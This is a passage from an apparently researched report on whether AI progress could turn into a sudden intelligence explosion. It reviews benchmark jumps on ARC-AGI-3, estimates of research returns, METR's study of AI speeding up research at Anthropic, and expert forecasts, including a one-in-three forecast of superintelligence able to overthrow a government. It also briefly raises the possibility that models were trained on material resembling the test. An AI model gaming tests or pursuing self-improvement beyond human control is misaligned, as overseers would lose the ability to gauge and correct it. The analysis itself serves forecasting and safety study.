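Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking wouldn't show how far apart they are.

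The problem arises even in chess, which has a much better scale than intelligence does. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and an 800-point lead means odds of a hundred to one, ignoring draws. Suppose a chess program improves as follows.

| Year | Elo rating | Odds against the year 1 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2050 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2100 | 1.8 |
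| 4 | 2300 | 5.6 |

Until year 3, progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds. The program then gains 200 points in one year, which would have taken four years at the earlier rate, so it is three years ahead of its trend. An analyst who instead draws a straight line through the odds, using the gain between years 2 and 3, will put it between seven and eight years ahead. Extending the odds exponentially gives three years again, because that is the same trend as a straight line in Elo. Changing the units doesn't affect the result as long as the trend is converted too, but people tend to draw a straight line on whichever scale they are using.

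Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. An instantaneous step, like Company A's on December 31, is a step on any continuous scale, although its size in years may vary. But growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may not be faster than exponential on another. For example, a measure that goes from 10 to 100, 10,000 and 100 million in successive years is growing faster than exponentially. Its base-10 logarithm goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is exponential growth, and taking the logarithm again gives a straight line.

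Taking the logarithm of a measure doesn't change whether its growth is singular (reaches infinity at a finite date). Ord extends this to any two measures that are "similar", meaning that whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. The rule fails when one of the measures has a maximum, as the percentage of questions an AI answers correctly does. Physicists faced a related problem when the first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at its outer boundary. They took decades to establish that the infinity came from the choice of coordinates and not from anything physical.

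### What an infinite time horizon would mean

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Hours of work are an attractive unit, and the measure has no built-in maximum.

The time horizon behaves much like the last column of the 50-step table. When the error rate falls to a tenth of its previous value, the tasks that AI completes half the time become about ten times longer. Like the average time between failures, the horizon becomes infinite when the errors stop. Ord points out that an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's collection, which are fairly routine professional jobs done on a computer. The AI might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person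 to learn something new. Another AI might be much better even at computer work, because it could solve harder problems with less computing power.

The measure also stops working at about two days of human work, which is when forecasters would most like to have it. METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, and METR says that its current version cannot estimate longer horizons.

A long horizon still matters a great deal in practice, as completing all 50 steps does, because an employer can give a week's project to an AI that rarely makes a fatal mistake but not to one that makes several a day. The horizon is less useful as evidence of an intelligence explosion, because an upward bend in the curve could mean that AI is speeding up its own development or that error rates on a limited set of tasks are approaching zero. Ord also doubts that a longer horizon would by itself shorten the generation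 time, because the horizon measures how long an AI can keep working, not how fast it works.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100% in eight months

The most striking recent jump in a test score was on ARC-AGI-3, the third in the series of tests that began with Chollet's visual puzzles. The AI plays unfamiliar games on a colored grid without instructions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them could complete. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best of four leading models at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

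Part of this rise comes from the scoring rule, which divides a strong human player's number of moves by the AI's and squares the result. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for that level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. Official runs end if the AI takes many more moves than that. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, completing only the first is worth at most a fifteenth of the total. An AI can therefore improve considerably before its score rises much.

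The early models had abilities that their scores didn't reflect. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Opus 4.7 discovered within six moves that one action rotated a container and another poured paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and scored 0%.

The setup also makes a large difference to scores. The standard setup discards a model's private reasoning after every move and drops the oldest part of the record once it gets too long. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarize the record. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's response that a standard setup without company-specific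 settings makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for GPT-6 Astra from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the setup and how much the model reasons.

Comparing OpenAI's releases on the standard setup alone best shows how much the models themselves improved. The last column shows how much the odds of success rose, with each score taken as a chance of success.

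| Model | Tested in 2026 | Score | Gain in percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.20% | | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | 0.2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 55 | 20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 8 | 1.4 |

Nearly all of the gain in percentage points came in September, but the odds rose by just as large a factor in July, so someone watching the odds would have had about two months' warning. The July factor is rough because scores this close to zero are unreliable. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the previous test in the series, does not treat scores below 5% as meaningful. Even so, progress between May and September was extremely fast on either scale.

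The gains from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra were much smaller on other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, rose from 65.7% to 72.6%. ARC Prize's *Results* shows a rise from 92.5% to 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. These gains multiply the odds of success by about 1.4 and 1.5, compared with 20 on ARC-AGI-3. If general ability had jumped, these two scores should have risen more.

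A particular ability may still have jumped. ARC Prize sees a "binary-like pattern" in which leading models that grasp a game's rules play it about as efficiently as people. GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes on the objects, rules and unfinished plans in each game, and on the adapted setup it needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. This resembles the missing attention patterns in Pythia, although nobody has looked inside GPT-6 Astra to check. OpenAI also found a leap in solving problems without writing out the reasoning. In its safety report on GPT-6.2, it describes GPT-6 Astra's result as a "dramatic jump above the pre-existing trend" (quoted by ptd, 2026, in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*).

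Another possibility is that developers trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the puzzles' number code for colors even though nobody had given it the code. The games in the official test are private and differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but does not rule it out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, called the model impressive but thought the key unanswered question was how robust its new ability was.

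Other companies caught up within a few weeks, whatever OpenAI's missing ingredient was. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% in early November, though it doesn't state the setups. OpenAI's result was also only months early. According to a comment on Hacker News, Chollet had expected a leading model to master the test in about a year, and it took six months. An ability can go from almost nothing to better than most people in half a year, at least in games with fixed rules and a definite end. AI research has neither, so a test of games cannot show whether skill at AI research would arrive in the same way.

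## Measurements of AI research

AI research is harder to score than a game, but people can measure how much work goes into AI software and how quickly the software improves. They can use those two measurements to estimate the returns ratio, r. In the growth models, a software intelligence explosion requires r to be above 1, and the threshold is higher if research also depends heavily on experiments.

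### How to estimate the returns ratio

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for some years, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose software efficiency doubles every nine months and research effort doubles every twelve. In three years efficiency doubles four times and effort three times, so r is 4/3, or 1.33. Ideas get harder to find, so efficiency grows steadily only when the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty. An analyst can therefore infer how fast the difficulty rose from how much the effort grew.

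Computer chess is one of the few fields with good records of both research effort and the resulting progress, and it provides the most careful estimate in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, estimate how many Elo points each update adds. Epoch AI converted those points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. It found an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so the true value could easily be above 1.

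Epoch AI had much less data on four other areas: image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and two kinds of software for solving mathematical problems. For each area it had a single data point, the average rate of improvement, and it measured research effort by how many people had written relevant papers. Its median estimates were all above 1, but it gives more weight to chess because the data on these areas is so limited.

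The table adds later estimates listed in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI. Daniel Eth, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made theirs for Forethought, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made theirs for Epoch AI. The last estimate in the table is Tadepalli's own.

| Source | Year | Domain | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
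| Epoch AI | 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | 2025 | AI software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | 2025 | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

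Software research has high returns compared with research in general. Epoch AI estimates returns of 0.25 and 0.32 for the whole US economy. Most central estimates for software are above 1, which mildly favors acceleration, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The estimates also share some data. For example, Epoch AI and Tadepalli use the same measurement of progress in image recognition.

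### Why the data are weak

Ho and Whitfill put little trust in their own figure of 1.89. They measured the research effort behind language models by counting papers on language processing and deep learning, which leaves out work in other fields that produced many of the ideas in these models. For example, the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, uses "residual connections", which owe a great deal to work on image recognition.

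They also estimated r using OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing power since late 2022. Staff doubled about 1.2 times a year and spending on computing power about 1.9 times, while the efficiency of language models doubled about 1.6 times. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, r is about 0.96. The estimate based on published papers was nearly 2.

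This second count has a similar fault, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r. Progress is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for the efficiency of language models and had to assume that the rate was constant, even though reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have increased it.

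Allowing for experiments changes the estimates even more. If the stock of chips is fixed, computing power has two-thirds of the weight in research, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, then only a third of the measured returns remain. The estimate of 1.89 falls to 0.63, and every other central estimate from Ho and Whitfill also falls below 1. Whether this correction is right depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

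### Can AI labor replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu used AI companies' spending to study whether computing power is a good substitute for researchers. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, so if it is a good substitute, companies should have bought a lot more of it per researcher. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

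Two ways of measuring the companies' research input gave opposite results. With input measured in raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which implies that researchers and chips are good substitutes. With input measured in experiments as large as each company's biggest training runs, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a company that added a million AI researchers but no experiments would make no more progress than before.

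Both answers come from the same history. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power as it became cheaper, which suggests that it is a good substitute for staff. But the biggest models grew so quickly that a single experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to salaries. If the price of computing power is measured by the cost of such an experiment, companies spent a growing share of their money on it as its price rose, probably because they could not replace it with more staff.

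The weakest data are on how much computing power goes into research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as on computing power for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. In the version with large experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The version with raw computing power uses better data, but allowing for the size of the biggest models changed σ enormously, when it should have made no difference if this version were correct.

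The published values of r could be high enough for an explosion or irrelevant, depending on a number that 27 observations cannot determine. Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now teach us more than further statistical analysis. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computing power and measure how much each group improves the software. It could also check how many methods discovered in small models still work in large ones.

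A third experiment would measure how much of the gains came from better algorithms and how much from better training data. Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if most of the gains came from data. They also admit that testing a method at the scale of the leading models takes as much computing power as training one of those models, so very few organizations could do it.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

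The estimates so far treat research labor as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the usual equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

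The next table applies Tadepalli's formula with σ between research tasks set at his baseline of 0.61. Each figure is total research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would achieve alone.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | AI labor is 10 times human labor | AI labor is 1,000 times human labor | Unlimited AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
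| 75% | 9.0 | 31 | 35 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 366 |

When AI can do only 26% of the tasks, adding AI labor hardly helps, because people still have to do the other 74%. Automating more tasks also soon stops helping if AI labor is only ten times human labor, because the same amount of AI labor has to cover more work.

#### The efficiency condition

Tadepalli's efficiency return is the returns ratio applied to the cost of running AI. He estimates it by combining four measurements of how quickly AI gets more efficient and comparing them with staff growth at leading AI companies, where the number of staff has doubled about 1.24 times a year. The last column gives the return that each measurement would imply by itself.

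| What became cheaper | Doublings of efficiency a year | Weight | Implied return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model that gets a fixed score on hard science questions | 1.69 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training a language model to a fixed standard | 1.43 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| The same, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 0.13 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Training an image-recognition model to a fixed standard | 1.33 | 1/6 | 1.07 |

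The weighted average is about 1.33 doublings a year, which makes the efficiency return 1.07. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. This separate figure is equivalent to 1.35 doublings a year, close to the weighted average.

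The very low measurement in the third row is a problem for predictions of an explosion. Researchers obtained it by retraining older types of model with and without particular improvements. They accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes that help more as models get bigger. With a fixed stock of chips, models could not keep growing in the same way, so much of this progress might stop. Epoch AI raises a similar concern, noting that hardware and software have improved at similar rates in the past, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas.

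#### The capability condition

No company publishes a full list of research tasks and which of them AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates progress in capability from METR's time horizons. The calculation has four steps.

1. Since 2023, the time horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days, or about 2.8 times a year.
2. Better software accounts for 46% of that growth. The rest came from using more computing power in training, so it does not count towards a software intelligence explosion.
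3. Each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This figure comes from the lengths of METR's tasks, on the assumption that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.
4. Tadepalli compares the rate at which the human share shrinks with the growth of research staff, allowing for how much the remaining human tasks hold up the rest. The resulting capability return is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1.

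The third step is the most doubtful. Only 15 of the 96 tasks in the sample take people more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours, but a research project can last months. Tadepalli fits the curve to tasks longer than four hours. If he had started from one hour, each doubling would automate only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability return would fall to about 1.4. Better data may not arrive soon, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

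#### What the simulation found

All the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli chose a range for each and drew 200,000 random combinations. In 95% of draws, the efficiency return fell between 0.45 and 2.52, and the capability return fell between 0.60 and 8.22. The median efficiency return was 1.07. The median capability return was 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, because the ranges for some inputs extend much further in the direction that lowers the return.

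Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49% of the draws. Only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%.

The 49% figure is the share of input combinations that lead to an intelligence explosion when the inputs come from ranges wide enough to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Different ranges would give a different percentage, even with the same model and data.

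The simulation is more useful for identifying what to measure. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

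The model leaves out several things that could matter a great deal. It includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of computing power for training or experiments cannot slow progress. If the pessimistic answer from Whitfill and Wu is right, 49% is far too high. On the other hand, the model treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only a more efficient worker on that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgment. It also does not cover what would happen once AI could do every research task.

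A draw that counts as an explosion may not be dramatic, because Tadepalli's conditions concern whether growth eventually keeps speeding up but set no minimum pace. If the lower of the two returns is 1.07, each doubling of all the research ever done raises the long-run growth rate by only about 5%. If it is 2.2, near the top of the simulated range, each doubling of research more than doubles the growth rate.

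### What AI companies report

AI companies can observe the automation of research directly. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divides its model development work into 378 kinds of task, weights them by the staff time they take, and rates how far AI has automated each one. The company reports that the share of its research work that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. OpenAI reports that AI agents do 3.1 workdays' worth for every human workday.

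Neither figure measures the returns ratio, r, because r depends on how much the software improves as well as how much work goes in. Anthropic's figure shows who does the work, and OpenAI's shows how much work goes in. Suppose two companies both quadruple their research effort by adding AI agents. Software efficiency doubles three times at the first company, so r is 1.5, but only once at the second, so r is 0.5. Both would report the same number of agent workdays, even though only the first could be heading for an explosion.

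An agent's workday may also be worth much less than a person's, because agents cost so little to run that they can be used to test ideas a human researcher would not have bothered with. The first 26% of research to be automated probably includes a lot of routine work, so that share is weak evidence of how hard the other 74% will be to automate.

Anthropic's figure is still useful as a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. If work that people supervise only at a high level counts as automated, the share left to people fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a drop of about a quarter. At the pace Tadepalli infers from time horizons, the share would have dropped by about 65%. Using the slower pace in his formula lowers the capability return from 3.45 to just under 1.

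The higher estimate could still be right, because people may continue to supervise work that AI could do alone, and five months is a short period for a share that started near zero. But the evidence suggests that the tasks an AI can complete half the time in tests can be much more demanding than the work researchers will actually hand over to it, and that the capability condition is less certain than it appears in the baseline.

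### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger before progress could sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving extremely quickly compared with other technologies. But he thinks that returns are diminishing sharply and that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, and he sees no sign of runaway acceleration. He acknowledges that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

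Naam links to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, for his picture of the feedback loop. They measure AI capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has added about 9% since coding agents launched. Research productivity doubles after eight points at 9% and after five at 15%.

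By these numbers the loop is too weak, but only by a factor of about 1.7. Naam's factor of five to ten would require a one-point rise to add just 1.5% to 3% today, given the same threshold. People who accept the economists' model therefore need another reason to believe the gap is that large. The economists are also less confident than Naam that an explosion is far off. They say the return has been rising and self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

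Cunningham and colleagues' result looks more pessimistic than Tadepalli's partly because it answers a different question. They estimate whether AI's help is strong enough now, while Tadepalli estimates whether progress would eventually accelerate if capability and efficiency kept responding to research as they have in the past. A loop that is too weak today can become strong enough once AI can do more of the work.

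The two models also use different evidence. The economists take the effect of AI on research from reported productivity gains. Tadepalli derives it from the time horizon and the lengths of tasks, which lets him use several years of data but requires more assumptions. Anthropic's figure suggests that his method may overstate the speed of automation, while the economists' 9% depends on engineers accurately reporting how much AI helps them. Neither model is reliable enough to justify rejecting the other, and both put the loop much closer to the threshold than Naam does.

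Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, doubts that AI safety debates should revolve around whether an intelligence explosion is near (*Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith, 2026). When he introduced Naam's essay in September, he had called himself agnostic and said that AI would probably soon be far better than people at most things with or without an explosion.

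### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Less than six weeks after Naam's essay, METR published much stronger evidence of acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. The team examined test results for released and unreleased models, computing power used in training, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

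Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration during the next year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica, results range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analyzed, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve rapidly at the narrow skills that AI research rewards while improving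 less at other valuable work.

METR's finding counts against Naam's claim that there is no sign of acceleration, but it does not show that the loop can sustain itself. AI companies have also been adding staff and chips, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without those additions. A one-time doubling is also compatible with any returns ratio. In Tadepalli's formula, AI that can do 26% of research tasks roughly doubles research output (first row of the earlier table). Whether output then keeps rising with chips and staff held fixed depends on how much each further round of research achieves.

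The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) draws a much bolder conclusion in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He cites METR's result as evidence that AI is already dramatically speeding up progress, and argues that fully automated AI research would compress a great deal of progress into a single year. He could be right even if r is below 1, provided the initial speedup is large. But his conclusion also requires that the other 74% of research can be automated, which METR's result supports only indirectly.

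METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Even with full access to that evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

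Companies could publish more without giving away their methods. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how quickly algorithms are getting more efficient inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Data on algorithmic efficiency would bear directly on the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulation. A breakdown of spending would replace the single news report from which Whitfill and Wu had to guess eleven years of spending on experiments.

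## What experts forecast and how far to trust it

People who can't see the evidence inside AI companies can still ask what AI researchers and practiced forecasters expect. Their forecasts are less helpful than they look, because most surveys are about when powerful AI will arrive, and very few cover how suddenly it will happen.

### Surveys and interviews

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them how likely this argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct: if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Slightly more than half gave it at least an even chance.

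That is much weaker than a 50% forecast of a sudden takeoff. The question assumes AI that does nearly all research, so the overall probability is lower. Progress could also become ten times faster without any jump, by speeding up about 60% a year for five years. The survey is also three years old. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", but the 2023 results still appear to be the latest.

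METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much smaller survey with a more precise question. They asked how likely effective compute was to grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight specialists in forecasting AI gave a median of 20%. Ten superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site, gave 8%.

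The medians were 20.5% and 18% if AI first beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The groups therefore nearly agreed on how such AI would affect the pace of progress, but they disagreed about the consequences. For extreme events such as world energy use doubling within a year, the specialists gave medians above 18% and the superforecasters below 0.5%. This gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration. The study had only 18 participants, and METR calls the results no more than suggestive.

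The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys LEAP, a large panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a round from April and May. The panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labor, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

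The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it does happen, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, and by 2050 at 50%. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The question is about whether and when it arrives, so someone who expects a sudden jump could give the same answer as someone who expects steady progress.

Interviews are better at bringing out people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

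The interviewees were much less united on whether an explosion would follow. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, most often about a shortage of computing power. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought automating research would need new ideas. The interviewers did not ask for probabilities, so these answers can't be turned into a percentage.

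### Individual forecasts

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark makes one of the boldest forecasts, a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He thinks AI research mostly consists of scaling up what works and fixing what breaks, so AI could automate it without having radical ideas. Most of his evidence comes from public test results. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. AI did less well at retraining small language models, a task closer to research, scoring 25% to 28% compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained.

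Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would probably have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, and now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away and that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons include rapid progress in fields with checkable answers and METR's findings at Anthropic. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. His forecast therefore holds only if this weakness hampers AI research less than other work, or if automated research soon removes it.

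Several other forecasts appeared in the same month. Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research during 2027. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new forecasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to these with a separate estimate in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), and reported a new forecast from Paul Christiano in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). The table compares these forecasts with two older figures that Christiano gave in an online exchange about takeoff speeds.

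| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, earlier | World output doubles in one year before it has doubled in four (event 3) | None | About 30% |
| Christiano, earlier | The more extreme takeoff that Yudkowsky imagines | None | 10–20% |
| Christiano, 2026 | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government, if nobody slows AI down | Within a year | 1 in 3 |
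| Clark | AI that could plausibly build its successor without people | End of 2028 | 60% or more |
| Erdil | An explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | The same | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can take over AI research | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
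| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expects it, no figure |

### Which disagreements are real

Clark's 60% and Erdil's 20% are compatible even though their deadlines are almost the same, because they cover different events. Clark's event is an AI that can build its successor, and such an AI might improve slowly at first or run short of chips. Someone who gives that event a 60% chance, and a one-in-three chance of leading to Erdil's explosion before 2029, would give the explosion a 20% chance. Erdil's two figures are also compatible, because a person can expect full automation around 2040 and still give an early explosion a 20% chance.

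Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the probability of the same event by the same date. Erdil puts it at 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both think the difference matters little for policy, because even a 20% chance is high enough to require a plan.

Christiano's new forecast also conflicts with Erdil's. Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, while Erdil's forecast allows about two years for the explosion. The condition that nobody slows AI down explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

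The widest gap is between LEAP's expert panel and Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. The panelists' answers imply about a 20% chance of general intelligence by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues give 35–65% to something at least as capable before 2028. Part of the gap may come from LEAP's definition, which requires a system to be affordable, on sale and recognized by a majority of panelists. Meeting those conditions could take a few years. The panelists also answered about six months before METR's report on Anthropic. These differences are unlikely to account for a gap of more than a decade, so the two groups probably also disagree about AI itself.

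That disagreement seems to be mostly about causes. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, guests on opposite sides disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, such as whether people can recover from a failure, but rarely about current facts. More data on what AI can do today may therefore not change many forecasters' minds unless they first agree on which results would count against their views.

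### Wording and the choice of respondents

Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. A machine that is better and cheaper at every task should also be able to do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

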